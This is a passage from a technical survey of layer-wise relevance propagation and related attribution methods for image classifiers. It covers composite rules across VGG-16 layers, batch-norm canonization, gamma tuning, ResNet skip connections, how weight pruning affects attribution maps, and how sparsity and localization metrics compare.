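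The test refutes the broad claim that top-layer weights never matter, but not the theorem. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, and keeping 0.25% of them leaves about 63 that can receive credit. Many neurons may then have no positive contribution left or share no credited input with other neurons, and the theorem excludes the zero and orthogonal columns that result. The convolutional layers below also mix credit only locally, so they cannot spread it from a few surviving positions across the image. The result is evidence that the collapse in VGG-16 depends on dense connections near the top.

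Zheng and colleagues also tested whether strong activations explain the insensitivity, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. They started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, or from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed when the pass started in a low layer, but not when it started high in the network. This counts against strong activations as the main cause. For z-plus, it is also what a product of non-negative matrices would produce, since after enough layers it no longer matters which neurons held the credit at the start.

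For Guided Backprop and RectGrad, alignment is the better explanation, because these methods filter the signal itself, so the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. For z-plus, alignment explains why the maps resemble the picture, but in a trained network that resemblance is only partial, so maps for different classes could still differ. The collapse towards rank one is needed to explain why they differ so little.

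## Using different rules in different layers

The z-plus rule gives smooth maps that hardly depend on the class, while LRP-0 gives maps that depend on the class but are noisy. Both faults build up over many layers, so a rule does less harm if it runs through only part of the network. A composite therefore assigns different rules to different layers. Researchers had drifted into this practice by judging maps by eye, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure its effect. For VGG-16, the usual composite looks like this:

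| Part of the network | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 fully connected layers | LRP-0, or epsilon with a small ε | Keep the classes apart |
| Most of the 13 convolutional layers | Alpha-beta (α = 1 or 2) or gamma | Avoid shattered gradients |
| The first convolutional layer, sometimes the first few | Flat or box | Give sensible credit to zero and negative pixel values |

### Why each rule goes where it does

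Suppose the last layer of a classifier has three inputs, which respond to fur, whiskers and floppy ears, and all three have an activation of 1. The weights are 3, 2 and −2 for "cat" and 3, −2 and 2 for "dog", so both classes have a logit of 3. The two rules start the backward pass very differently:

| Rule | Credits for "cat" | Credits for "dog" | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3, 2, −2 | 3, −2, 2 | 87° |
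| z-plus | 1.8, 1.2, 0 | 1.8, 0, 1.2 | 46° |

Under LRP-0, the ear neuron has a relevance of −2 for "cat". If the layers below use z-plus, they pass this negative relevance to whatever activated the ear neuron, so the dog's ears count against "cat" in the final map. A composite can therefore show evidence against a class, although the positive rules in the lower layers still narrow the difference between the classes.

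Alpha-beta has another problem in the top layer, where a logit can be negative. If two inputs contribute 1 and −3 to a class, its logit is −2. The z-plus rule assigns all of that −2 to the first input, so the only input that supported the class appears to oppose it. LRP-0 correctly assigns 1 to the first input and −3 to the second.

In the convolutional layers, steady maps matter more than class selectivity, because the fully connected layers have already determined which features count for the class. Using LRP-0 for these 13 additional layers would produce maps that suffer from shattered gradients, whereas alpha-beta and gamma give steadier ones. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' example maps, alpha-beta lost the object when applied in the upper layers but avoided the noise when applied in the lower layers.

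The last step needs flat or the box rule because a pixel's contribution depends on which colour has the value zero.

### From fine detail to a coarse blob

The flat rule is usually applied only to the first layer, but it can also be applied from a higher layer down to the input, as in the coarser maps that Bach and colleagues made in 2016.

Each additional flat layer spreads a neuron's relevance over a wider patch. In VGG-16, the patch is 3 by 3 pixels if flat covers only the first convolutional layer, 10 by 10 if it covers the first three and the pooling layer between them, and 212 by 212 if it covers the whole convolutional stack. The middle of the patch receives more credit than the edges because more paths lead to it. For example, along one row of pixels, two flat layers with filters of width 3 divide a relevance of 9 into 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With flat throughout the stack, roughly two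 thirds of a neuron's credit lands within 28 pixels of the centre along each axis. The map then becomes a set of overlapping blobs, one for each position in the final 7 by 7 grid.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the change with a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. Without flat, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the fur pattern. With flat in the whole stack, it marks only the general region where the cat is. This coarse map resembles the output of Class Activation Mapping, which enlarges a weighted sum of the last convolutional channels to the size of the picture. It still separates the cat from the dog, whereas a detailed map made with alpha-beta in every layer did not. The level of detail in a map therefore doesn't indicate its class sensitivity, which here came from the rule in the fully connected layers.

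*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, likewise describes the flat rule as a way for users to set the resolution of a map. The resolution affects what a reader can learn from the map. In one of Bach and colleagues' pictures, an older type of classifier responded to black pebbles in the snow as well as to a dog's eyes, and a coarse map could easily hide that mistake.

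### Measuring localization

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites on two networks, CaffeNet and VGG-16. For CaffeNet, they used about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs, which often contain several kinds of object, and made one attribution map for each class present, about 15,000 in all. For VGG-16, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with one class. They always explained the score for the labelled class, even if the network had predicted another.

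Their measure is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box, divided by the share of the picture that the box covers. If a box covers a quarter of the picture and receives 60% of the positive relevance, the score is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. A map that gives every pixel equal credit scores 1, whatever the size of the box.

| Method | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
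|---|---|---|
| Best composite | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| z-plus in every layer | 1.486 | unclear |
| Equal credit | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(The paper's ImageNet results print the label for alpha-beta with α = 2 twice, so it is unclear which row belongs to z-plus.)

The best composite scored 28% higher than LRP-0 on Pascal VOC and 41% higher on ImageNet. Z-plus scored low on Pascal VOC, as expected of a rule that gives similar maps for every class, since many of these pictures contain objects of more than one class. Scores from the two collections are not comparable, because the highest possible score depends on the size of the box around the object. For example, the maximum is 1.25 when the box fills 80% of the picture.

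The test assumes that the networks rely mainly on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by replacing either the box or everything outside it with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit of the correct class more than covering the background did, especially when the object was small. This supports the assumption on average but not for every picture. Bach and colleagues had found that a similar network, also trained on Pascal VOC, used chandeliers as evidence for "chair" in living rooms. A faithful map of such a picture would credit the chandelier and therefore score lower on the test.

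### Merging batch normalization

Many newer networks have a batch normalization layer after each convolution. Once training is over, this layer subtracts a stored mean m from the neuron's sum, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned weight g and adds a learned constant b. All four numbers are fixed, so the layer can be merged into the convolution before it. If the convolution has weights w and bias c, the merged layer has

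new weight = (g / s) w

new bias = (g / s)(c − m) + b

Merging a normalization layer into the layer before it leaves the network's output unchanged for every picture, but it can change the attribution map. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −3 and no bias, so its sum is −2. If normalization subtracts m = −4 and its other steps change nothing, the result is 2. Suppose the neuron's relevance is also 2. A method that passes relevance through the normalization layer unchanged must then divide by the earlier sum of −2, so LRP-0 gives the inputs −1 and 3, reversing both signs. In the merged layer, the bias becomes 4 and the sum is 2, so LRP-0 gives the inputs 1 and −3 and the bias 4.

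Rewriting a network in this way is called canonization. In their paper on value bounds, Binder and colleagues treat it as a common assumption in LRP. Canonization removes one source of disagreement between equivalent networks, but it does not make the rules satisfy implementation invariance in general, because equivalent networks can differ in other ways.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) extended canonization to more complicated designs. In a DenseNet, each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks and applies normalization, then ReLU, then convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalization and the ReLU, which requires a ReLU with a different threshold, and then merge the normalization into the convolution that follows. Padding makes this kind of merger harder because the new bias has to vary with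 position in the grid.

They tested canonization on pictures from 50 ImageNet classes. With a composite of the epsilon and z-plus rules, the scores before and after were:

| Network | Relevance inside the box (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
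| ResNet-18 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Localization improved in all four networks, but the maps became less robust in three and less class-sensitive in two. Pahde and colleagues suggest that maps for different classes become more alike because they all concentrate on the object. They may be right, but a rule that had lost class sensitivity would produce the same result in pictures with one object. Canonization can also reduce faithfulness, which fell from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0 with an alpha-beta composite (α = 2, β = 1).

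### How much gamma?

A composite that uses gamma also needs a value for it. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, worked out how far the rule can inflate relevance. If the relevances entering a layer have absolute values that add up to 1, those leaving it add up to at most

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions in any active neuron, leaving biases aside. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and −2.9, c is 0.97. The limit is then 59 for γ = 0, which is LRP-0, and 2.9 for γ = 1. The limits multiply from layer to layer. For ten layers with c = 0.5, the overall limit is about 59,000 for γ = 0 and 165 for γ = 1. Real maps may stay far below these limits, but the formula explains why even a modest γ can remove so much noise.

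When γ is too large, the gamma rule produces maps that are less specific to the class, as z-plus does. Maess and colleagues explained VGG-16's scores for 100 ImageNet pictures, using the box rule in the first layer and the gamma rule in the rest of the first three blocks. The maps were noisy at γ = 0.005, and smooth but less specific to the class at γ = 0.3. A score that combines stability with class sensitivity was best at γ = 0.04. Pixel-flipping scores, however, were best at γ = 0.3, which Maess and colleagues give as their example of low class sensitivity.

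These values don't carry over to other designs. Binder and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and a transformer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and they report in the supplement to the 2026 conference version of their paper that faithfulness worsened when γ was too low or β too high. For one of the transformer's maps, they describe γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate.

Pahde and colleagues searched more systematically for good values of γ in VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups (low, middle and high convolutional layers, and fully connected layers) and tried γ = 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 in each. This gave 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, or 2,592 when each is run with and without canonization.

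No combination was best for everything. Robustness depended on the value of γ in the lowest layers, while class sensitivity depended most on the value in the fully connected layers. The best value in the lowest layers for faithfulness changed considerably with canonization, but high values there did appear to improve faithfulness, localization and sparsity. This supports the usual composite's emphasis on positive contributions in those layers. The curves behind most of these findings average over all settings of the other three groups, so they can hide combinations that work unusually well or badly.

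### Evolutionary search

A grid search becomes impractical if every layer has its own setting. With six values for each of VGG-16's 16 layers, there would be 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm instead. The algorithm draws 100 candidate settings at random, scores the maps they produce, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the better candidates, repeating this up to 300 times.

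The search tuned VGG-16's maps on 64 ImageNet pictures. It used a single rule throughout the network, either alpha-beta or epsilon, but let the rule's setting vary by layer. The targets were faithfulness, sparsity and robustness:

| Method | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned alpha-beta | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Tuned epsilon | 0.72 | 0.85 |
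| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| LRP-0 | 0.49 | 1.16 |

The faithfulness scores are hard to use because the paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, yet reports 1.46 for tuned alpha-beta. The sparsity formula doesn't match the reported values either. It can't give a value below 1, and it rises as credit spreads out, when sparsity should fall. The reported values probably come from the Gini index, which fits their range.

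Even without these problems, the comparison would favour the tuned rules, because the search optimised them for the same metrics used to rank them. The comparison also does not settle whether composites are worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues tried searching for combinations of rules across layers, and these did not consistently beat a single rule, but they found the larger search difficult and resource-intensive. They did not include a standard composite among the baselines.

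### Tuning a map to a metric

When Zhang and colleagues tuned alpha-beta for faithfulness or robustness, the maps from this search highlighted broad regions, but tuning for sparsity produced maps that traced the outlines of objects. Only the target of the search had changed, not the network, so the outlines are weak evidence for their suggestion that the network may recognise objects by their contours, much as early stages of human vision respond to edges.

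Tuning can exploit the weaknesses of any metric. A map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly robust but contains no information about the picture. Most ImageNet objects are near the centre, as Pahde and colleagues point out, so a blob in the middle of every map would localize them fairly well. Tuning for localization is especially risky when the aim is to find faults. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, it would favour rules that moved credit from the tag to the horse, which would hide the fault.

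Zhang and colleagues warn that "gamed" explanations could create misplaced confidence in flawed models. One precaution is to tune on one set of pictures with one metric, then test on different pictures with a different metric. Another is to fix the settings before comparing networks, because otherwise a difference between two maps may come from the tuning.

### Skip connections

Composites assign a rule to each layer, but a ResNet also performs additions between layers, where each skip connection rejoins the convolutions it bypassed. Relevance has to be divided between the two branches at each addition, because copying it into both, as backpropagation does with a gradient, would double the total. ResNet-50 has 16 of these additions, so copying could increase the total by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

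LRP-0 can treat the addition of the skip and convolutional branches as a neuron with two inputs, but, as elsewhere, it assigns large relevances of opposite sign when the inputs nearly cancel. For example, if the skip branch supplies 5 and the convolutional branch supplies −4, the sum is 1, and LRP-0 splits a relevance of 2 into 10 for the skip branch and −8 for the convolutional branch.

At the ECCV conference in 2024, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed to divide it by absolute size:

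R_skip = R × |h_skip| / (|h_skip| + |h_conv|)

R_conv = R × |h_conv| / (|h_skip| + |h_conv|)

where h_skip and h_conv are the values the two branches supply. In the example, the branches receive 1.11 and 0.89. The shares always add up to R and can't explode. The price is that the convolutional branch receives positive credit even though it lowered the sum.

They used z-plus for the other layers and passed relevance through batch normalization unchanged. To test the maps, they used pixel-flipping (deletion) and its reverse, which adds the top-scored pixels to an empty picture first (insertion). The final score is the insertion result minus the deletion result. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 gave:

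| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuki and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 |
| Original LRP | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.011 |

On a collection of bird photographs, the new method scored 0.582 and the next best 0.457.

Much of the advantage comes from rounding the finished map to eight levels, a step unrelated to skip connections. Otsuki and colleagues do this because the raw scores concentrate too heavily on irrelevant regions. In a version that sent no relevance through the simplest skip connections, those that copy their input unchanged, rounding raised the score from 0.376, about level with Grad-CAM, to 0.510. Sending relevance through those connections as well raised it further, to 0.517 with an equal split and 0.545 with the split by size. After rounding, the scores in the map no longer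 have to add up to the output, although the relevance did before.

The experiments don't show how the method compares with a composite on a canonized ResNet, because the only LRP baseline was the original version. They also don't test class sensitivity, although running z-plus through all the layers of a ResNet-50 risks the collapse described in the last section. Insertion and deletion scores for one class per picture would not reveal that collapse.

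## Attribution in networks with pruned weights

The rules and composites described so far all explain a fixed network. Pruning changes the network by removing some of its weights. (Pruned LRP, despite its name, removes relevance, not weights.) A pruned network has fewer connections that can receive credit, but whether its attribution maps improve depends partly on the propagation rule and more on how the smaller network classifies.

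### What a removed weight does to the shares

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those with the smallest absolute values. The weight matrix keeps its size, so the network runs only slightly faster on ordinary hardware. Filter pruning shrinks the layers by removing whole filters, along with their output channels and the next layer's weights for those channels. Developers usually retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy, keeping the removed weights at zero.

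In the example layer, setting the weight of input 2 to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1. With the output as the class score, the five scores change as follows:

| Rule | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, −1, 0, 0 |
| z-plus | 1.33, 0.67, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| W-squared | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 1.5, 0 | 0.09, 0, 0.09, 0.82, 0 |
| Flat | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

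Input 2 loses its credit under every rule except flat, and its share goes to the other inputs. Under z-plus, the share of input 1 rises from two thirds to the whole, but input 1's score still falls because the neuron has less relevance to divide. Under LRP-0, the shares of inputs 1 and 3 double while the neuron's relevance halves, so their scores stay the same. In a deeper network, these two changes cancel only if the same neurons stay active in the layers above.

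The flat rule still assigns a fifth of the relevance to the pruned link, unless the software deletes links with zero weight. Filter pruning rarely causes this problem, because composites normally use the flat rule only in the first layer. Pruning a filter there removes neurons but no pixels, so each remaining neuron still divides its relevance among the same pixels.

Two other cuts show that the size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect on a map. Input 4 has the largest weight, but removing that weight changes nothing for this picture under LRP-0 or z-plus, because the input's activation is zero. Removing the weight of input 1 leaves contributions of 1 and −1, which cancel. The neuron then outputs zero, so all five inputs receive no credit, even though four of the weights are unchanged.

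These are the direct effects of pruning, with everything else held fixed. In a real network, the altered activations also change what later layers compute, and retraining then changes the surviving weights. The pruned network is therefore a different classifier and may rely on different parts of the image, so its attribution map can differ from the original network's and still be faithful to the pruned network.

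### Correct answers with shifted maps

An early warning came from Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*. They pruned a VGG-16 trained on Pascal VOC photographs in two ways. One removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each of 16 rounds, with retraining after each, until 97% were gone. The other removed 70% of the channels at once and then retrained the network. For pictures that each network classified correctly, they checked whether the highest point of the map lay on the labelled object:

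| Method | Original | 97% of weights removed | 70% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80.2% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| z-plus | 65.5% | 60.2% | 61.1% |

Park and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks use shortcuts that people find hard to interpret. If so, the maps' shift away from the object accurately reflects what the networks use. The test measures only localization, so it can't be used to distinguish this from a loss of faithfulness in the maps.

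The remedy was to penalise differences between the old and new maps during retraining. For the network with 97% of its weights removed, this raised the Grad-CAM figure to between 79% and 80%. It also improved the classifier itself, raising mean average precision, a measure of classification quality, from 87.4 to about 90, compared with 91.8 for the original network.

### Moderate and heavy pruning

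Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, looked for a level of pruning that improves attribution maps. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and removed 10, 20, 30, 50 or 70% of the weights, smallest first. After each pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained them. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the full network.

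The Gini index of the plain gradient map peaked at about 10% pruning, and that of Integrated Gradients at about 20%. Faithfulness was measured with ROAD, a form of pixel-flipping that fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. The gradient maps were most faithful at 20% pruning, and at higher levels they remained more faithful than those of the unpruned network. The faithfulness of Integrated Gradients hardly changed up to 20% pruning and was highest at 50 to 70%.

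The paper nevertheless concludes, from other evidence, that heavy pruning harms explanations. Background noise began to return to the example maps from 50% pruning upwards. The researchers also grouped the network's internal activations into recurring visual patterns for the class "parachute". At 10 to 20% pruning, these patterns still showed mainly canopies and sky. From 30% they increasingly mixed in unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. The Integrated Gradients maps therefore scored best on faithfulness in the networks whose internal patterns were hardest to name, so a map can be accurate about a network that is itself difficult to understand.

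Heavy pruning doesn't always disturb an attribution map. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) shows an example from a small digit classifier, where the map still marks the same strokes after 95% pruning. Recognising a digit probably needs far less of a network than recognising a parachute.

### Clearer maps without a higher Gini index

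In *Smaller is Better*, a second study from 2025, Suwal, Garg and colleagues used much lighter pruning. They chose classifiers for American and German traffic signs because, they said, cars need compact and transparent models. They removed about 20% of the weights, or 10% of the structure in whole units such as filters, either before or after training. They compared gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

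The maps of the pruned networks generally looked clearer. For example, the outline of a pedestrian stood out on a crossing sign. The Gini index did not reflect this improvement. For VGG-16, pruning after training changed the index by at most 0.01 on both collections, while removing whole units before training lowered it by 0.21 to 0.25 on the American signs. For ResNet-18, the changes ranged from −0.02 to 0.03.

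The two results are compatible because the Gini index ignores where the scores lie, so moving credit from scattered background pixels to an outline can leave it unchanged. But the claim that the maps look clearer then depends on a viewer's judgement of a few pictures, and people tend to prefer maps that trace objects whether or not the network used the outline.

When the top-scored pixels were removed, accuracy on the American signs mostly fell faster in the pruned networks, which the paper interprets as a sign of greater faithfulness. On the German signs, the curves overlapped with those of the unpruned network. Comparing such curves across networks is risky because pixel-flipping was designed to compare several maps of one classifier, where a steeper fall has to come from a better ranking of the pixels. Between two classifiers, it may only mean that one is more sensitive to missing pixels.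 The unpruned ResNet-18's almost flat curve could reflect poor maps or a robust classifier. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would help to separate these explanations.

### Medical images at 95% sparsity

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in steps of 5%, up to 95%. They applied the networks to chest X-rays with 20 labels and to photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. For attribution they used Grad-CAM, whose maps depend on both the activations and the gradients of a late convolutional layer.

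The researchers compared four ways to choose which weights to prune. One removes the smallest weights, and another removes weights at random. SNIP keeps weights for which the weight times the gradient of the training error is large, much as gradient times input scores pixels. GraSP keeps weights that help gradients flow during later training. For each pruned network's attribution map, the researchers measured how much the top fifth of pixels overlapped with the top fifth in the original network's map, and how much hiding the top-scored regions lowered the predicted probability.

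The overlap declined gradually with SNIP, while with GraSP it dropped at once and then levelled off. Faithfulness scores for both methods stayed fairly stable up to 95% sparsity. The maps had shifted but still highlighted regions that affected the prediction. Removing the smallest weights hardly changed the maps at first, then ruined them abruptly at high sparsity, whereas removing weights at random ruined them almost immediately.

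To find out why, Khalid and colleagues counted how many gradients and activations in the layer used by Grad-CAM were close to zero. For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays at 95% sparsity, the figures were:

| Weights removed by | Retrained afterwards? | Gradients near zero | Activations near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | Yes | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | Yes | 76.3% | 55.7% |
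| Smallest size | No | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Random choice | No | 96.5% | 32.1% |

They attribute the bad maps to this collapse of the gradients, since the features were still active. This explanation is incomplete because they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would not change the rescaled map. Near-zero gradients do indicate that the class score hardly responds to the features any more. Classification also collapsed at high sparsity, so the classifier had most likely stopped working, and a nearly blank map of such a network may be quite faithful.

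The differences in the retraining column also complicate the comparison, as Khalid and colleagues acknowledge. SNIP and GraSP selected weights before the networks learned the medical task, whereas the other two methods pruned a trained classifier without retraining it. The study therefore can't show that gradient-based selection preserves attribution maps better than selection by weight size. It does show that the choice of weights matters within each pair, because SNIP and GraSP gave different results under the same training.

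### Relevance as a guide to pruning

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its use, as input 4 of the example shows. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, therefore turned LRP round and used relevance to decide what to remove:

1. Take a few reference pictures from each class and run z-plus from the correct class down through the network. Start each pass with a relevance of 1, so that confident predictions don't count for more.
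2. Add up the relevance in each filter's channel over all positions and pictures.
3. Remove the 5% of filters with the least relevance.
4. Retrain if there is enough data, and repeat.

Conservation makes scores from different layers comparable. The other criteria, based on weights, gradients or activation times gradient, needed separate normalization in each layer. Without it, pruning by these criteria sometimes removed so much of one layer that it cut the input off from the output.

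With retraining, LRP's advantage was modest on VGG-16 and larger on ResNet-50. After 55% of the filters were removed, VGG-16's accuracy on a dataset of 15 scene categories was 84.0% with LRP and 83.0% with the next-best criterion. For ResNet-50, the figures were 85.4% and 80.3%. The criterion matters more without retraining, because retraining lets a network recover from a poor choice of filters to remove. When Yeom and colleagues cut ImageNet networks down to three classes using ten images per class and no retraining, LRP outperformed activation times gradient by up to 61.8 percentage points on ResNet-18.

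They left open whether another LRP rule would do better. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, searched for one by choosing rules separately for four groups of layers and maximising the average accuracy over 20 levels of pruning. On the same kind of three-class task, again without retraining, they recorded the largest share of filters each method could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy:

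| Network | Tuned LRP | LRP composite chosen for faithful maps | Rule of Yeom and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26% | 23% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-18 | 41% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |

These pruning rates depend on the task being easy. With all 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16 could lose only a few percent of their filters before accuracy fell.

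A simple setting, the epsilon rule in every convolutional layer, worked well across the networks. This is surprising because the rule produces noisy pixel maps. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the noise is weaker in the middle of the network and partly averages out when the scores of a whole channel are added. Class sensitivity may also play a part. Z-plus relevance in the lower layers hardly depends on the class, which makes it less suitable for keeping only the filters needed for three classes. The search also favoured removing filters with relevance close to zero before those with strongly negative relevance. A filter that counts against a class may keep the network from choosing that class wrongly.

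A rule that produces good maps may not work as well for pruning. In a vision transformer, a composite designed for faithful maps allowed the removal of 51% of the attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the picture, while the tuned rule allowed 66%. Pruning tests the scores inside the network, whereas pixel-flipping tests the scores at its input. The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* found that removing the highest-scoring neurons from a convolutional layer of ResNet-152 quickly destroyed accuracy, while the order of removal made little difference in a dense layer near the output.

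### The same output by another route

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed why pruning can fail when it is itself used as an explanation. Such an explanation would search for the smallest set of neurons that still produces the original output for a single image, and treat that set as the reason for the output.

Suppose two neurons, A and C, both have an activation of 1. The next layer computes P = ReLU(A) and Q = ReLU(C − 2A), and the class score is P + Q. P is 1 and Q is 0, so the score is 1, and all of it comes from A through P. If A is removed, P falls to 0, but Q rises to 1 because A no longer inhibits it. The score is still 1, but all of it now comes from C through Q, which was inactive in the original network.

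*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), a forerunner of the pathway study, reports that about half of all neurons in a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 are silent in this way for an average picture. As a deliberate worst case, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning procedure that spares silent neurons while preserving the output, and ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When it had removed 90% of the neurons, about 69% of those left had originally been silent. An existing method that learns a gate for each neuron selected far fewer silent neurons when all gates started fully open, but they still made up about 8% of its selection.

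Their alternative is to select neurons by contribution. One version scores each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, and the other applies Integrated Gradients to the neuron with zero as the reference. Both give an inactive neuron a score of zero, so in the example they select A and P. The method then holds every unselected neuron at its original value instead of setting it to zero, so inactive neurons stay inactive. The gradient through the selected neurons serves as the attribution map.

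The maps changed when the weights were randomized. In tests that removed the top-scored pixels and retrained the classifier, they did about as well as Grad-CAM and much better than gradient times input or Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels. These results support selecting neurons by their contribution, though the gradient-based version can miss neurons whose effect has saturated.

### Why sparse weights need not give sparse maps

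Weight sharing limits how far pruning can concentrate an attribution map. In a first layer with 64 filters of size 3×3 and stride 1, the red value of each pixel away from the border is multiplied by all nine red weights of every filter, or 576 weights in total. Pruning 90% of them leaves about 58, and the same 58 apply to every such pixel. Pruning therefore can't disconnect the background while leaving the object connected. Only activations and gradients, which vary with the image, can make one region score higher than another.

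Setting weights to zero does not reliably produce zero activations either. In the chest X-ray ResNet, pruning the smallest 95% of weights lowered the share of near-zero activations from 58.4% to 3.4%. In the DenseNet, the share rose from 14.9% to 27.8%. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) similarly reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. Extreme pruning can also change how a rule behaves over many layers, as in the test of alignment theory that removed most of the weights from VGG-16.

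The evidence for more faithful maps is a little stronger, since light pruning with retraining improved the gradient maps on ImageNette, but the traffic-sign results were mixed, and comparing maps from different networks is still a weakness. Either way, a developer who installs a pruned classifier should recompute its maps, because the original network's maps explain a different classifier, even where the two give the same answers.

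## How sparse and dense explanations compare in tests

Whether a sparse or a dense map does better depends heavily on the test. Measures of sparsity favour sparse maps by definition, and some measures of accuracy also favour one kind of map over the other.

### What each metric rewards

The Gini index ignores the signs of the scores and sorts them by size. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of features that act together, gives the usual formula:

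G = 1 − 2 × sum over k of (r_k / r_total) × (n − k + 0.5) / n

where r_k is the kth smallest absolute score, r_total is the sum of all absolute scores and n is the number of pixels. If a share q of the pixels have equal scores and the rest have none, the index is 1 − q.

Entropy measures how widely the scores spread, so a lower value means a sparser map:

H = − sum over i of p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is pixel i's share of the total absolute score. A survey of object detection, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), describes a simpler measure, the highest score divided by the mean, which a single extreme pixel can dominate. None of these measures depends on where the scores lie.

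Two other metrics compare the map with a mask of the pixels that should matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* introduced both:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole picture

rank accuracy = how many of the K highest-scoring pixels lie inside the mask / K

where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Mass accuracy needs non-negative scores. With relevance of 2 inside the mask and −1 outside, for example, it would be 2 / 1, or 200%.

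Pixel-flipping needs no mask. One way to summarise its curve is the average

A = (1 / (n + 1)) × sum from k = 0 to n of f(x_k) / f(x)

where x_k is the picture after the test has removed the k highest-scoring pixels. A lower average is better.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and the object covers the first two. Each of these adds 0.5 to a class score of 1, and the background adds nothing. Four possible maps score as follows, with ties broken at random and averaged:

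| Map | Gini index | Entropy | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

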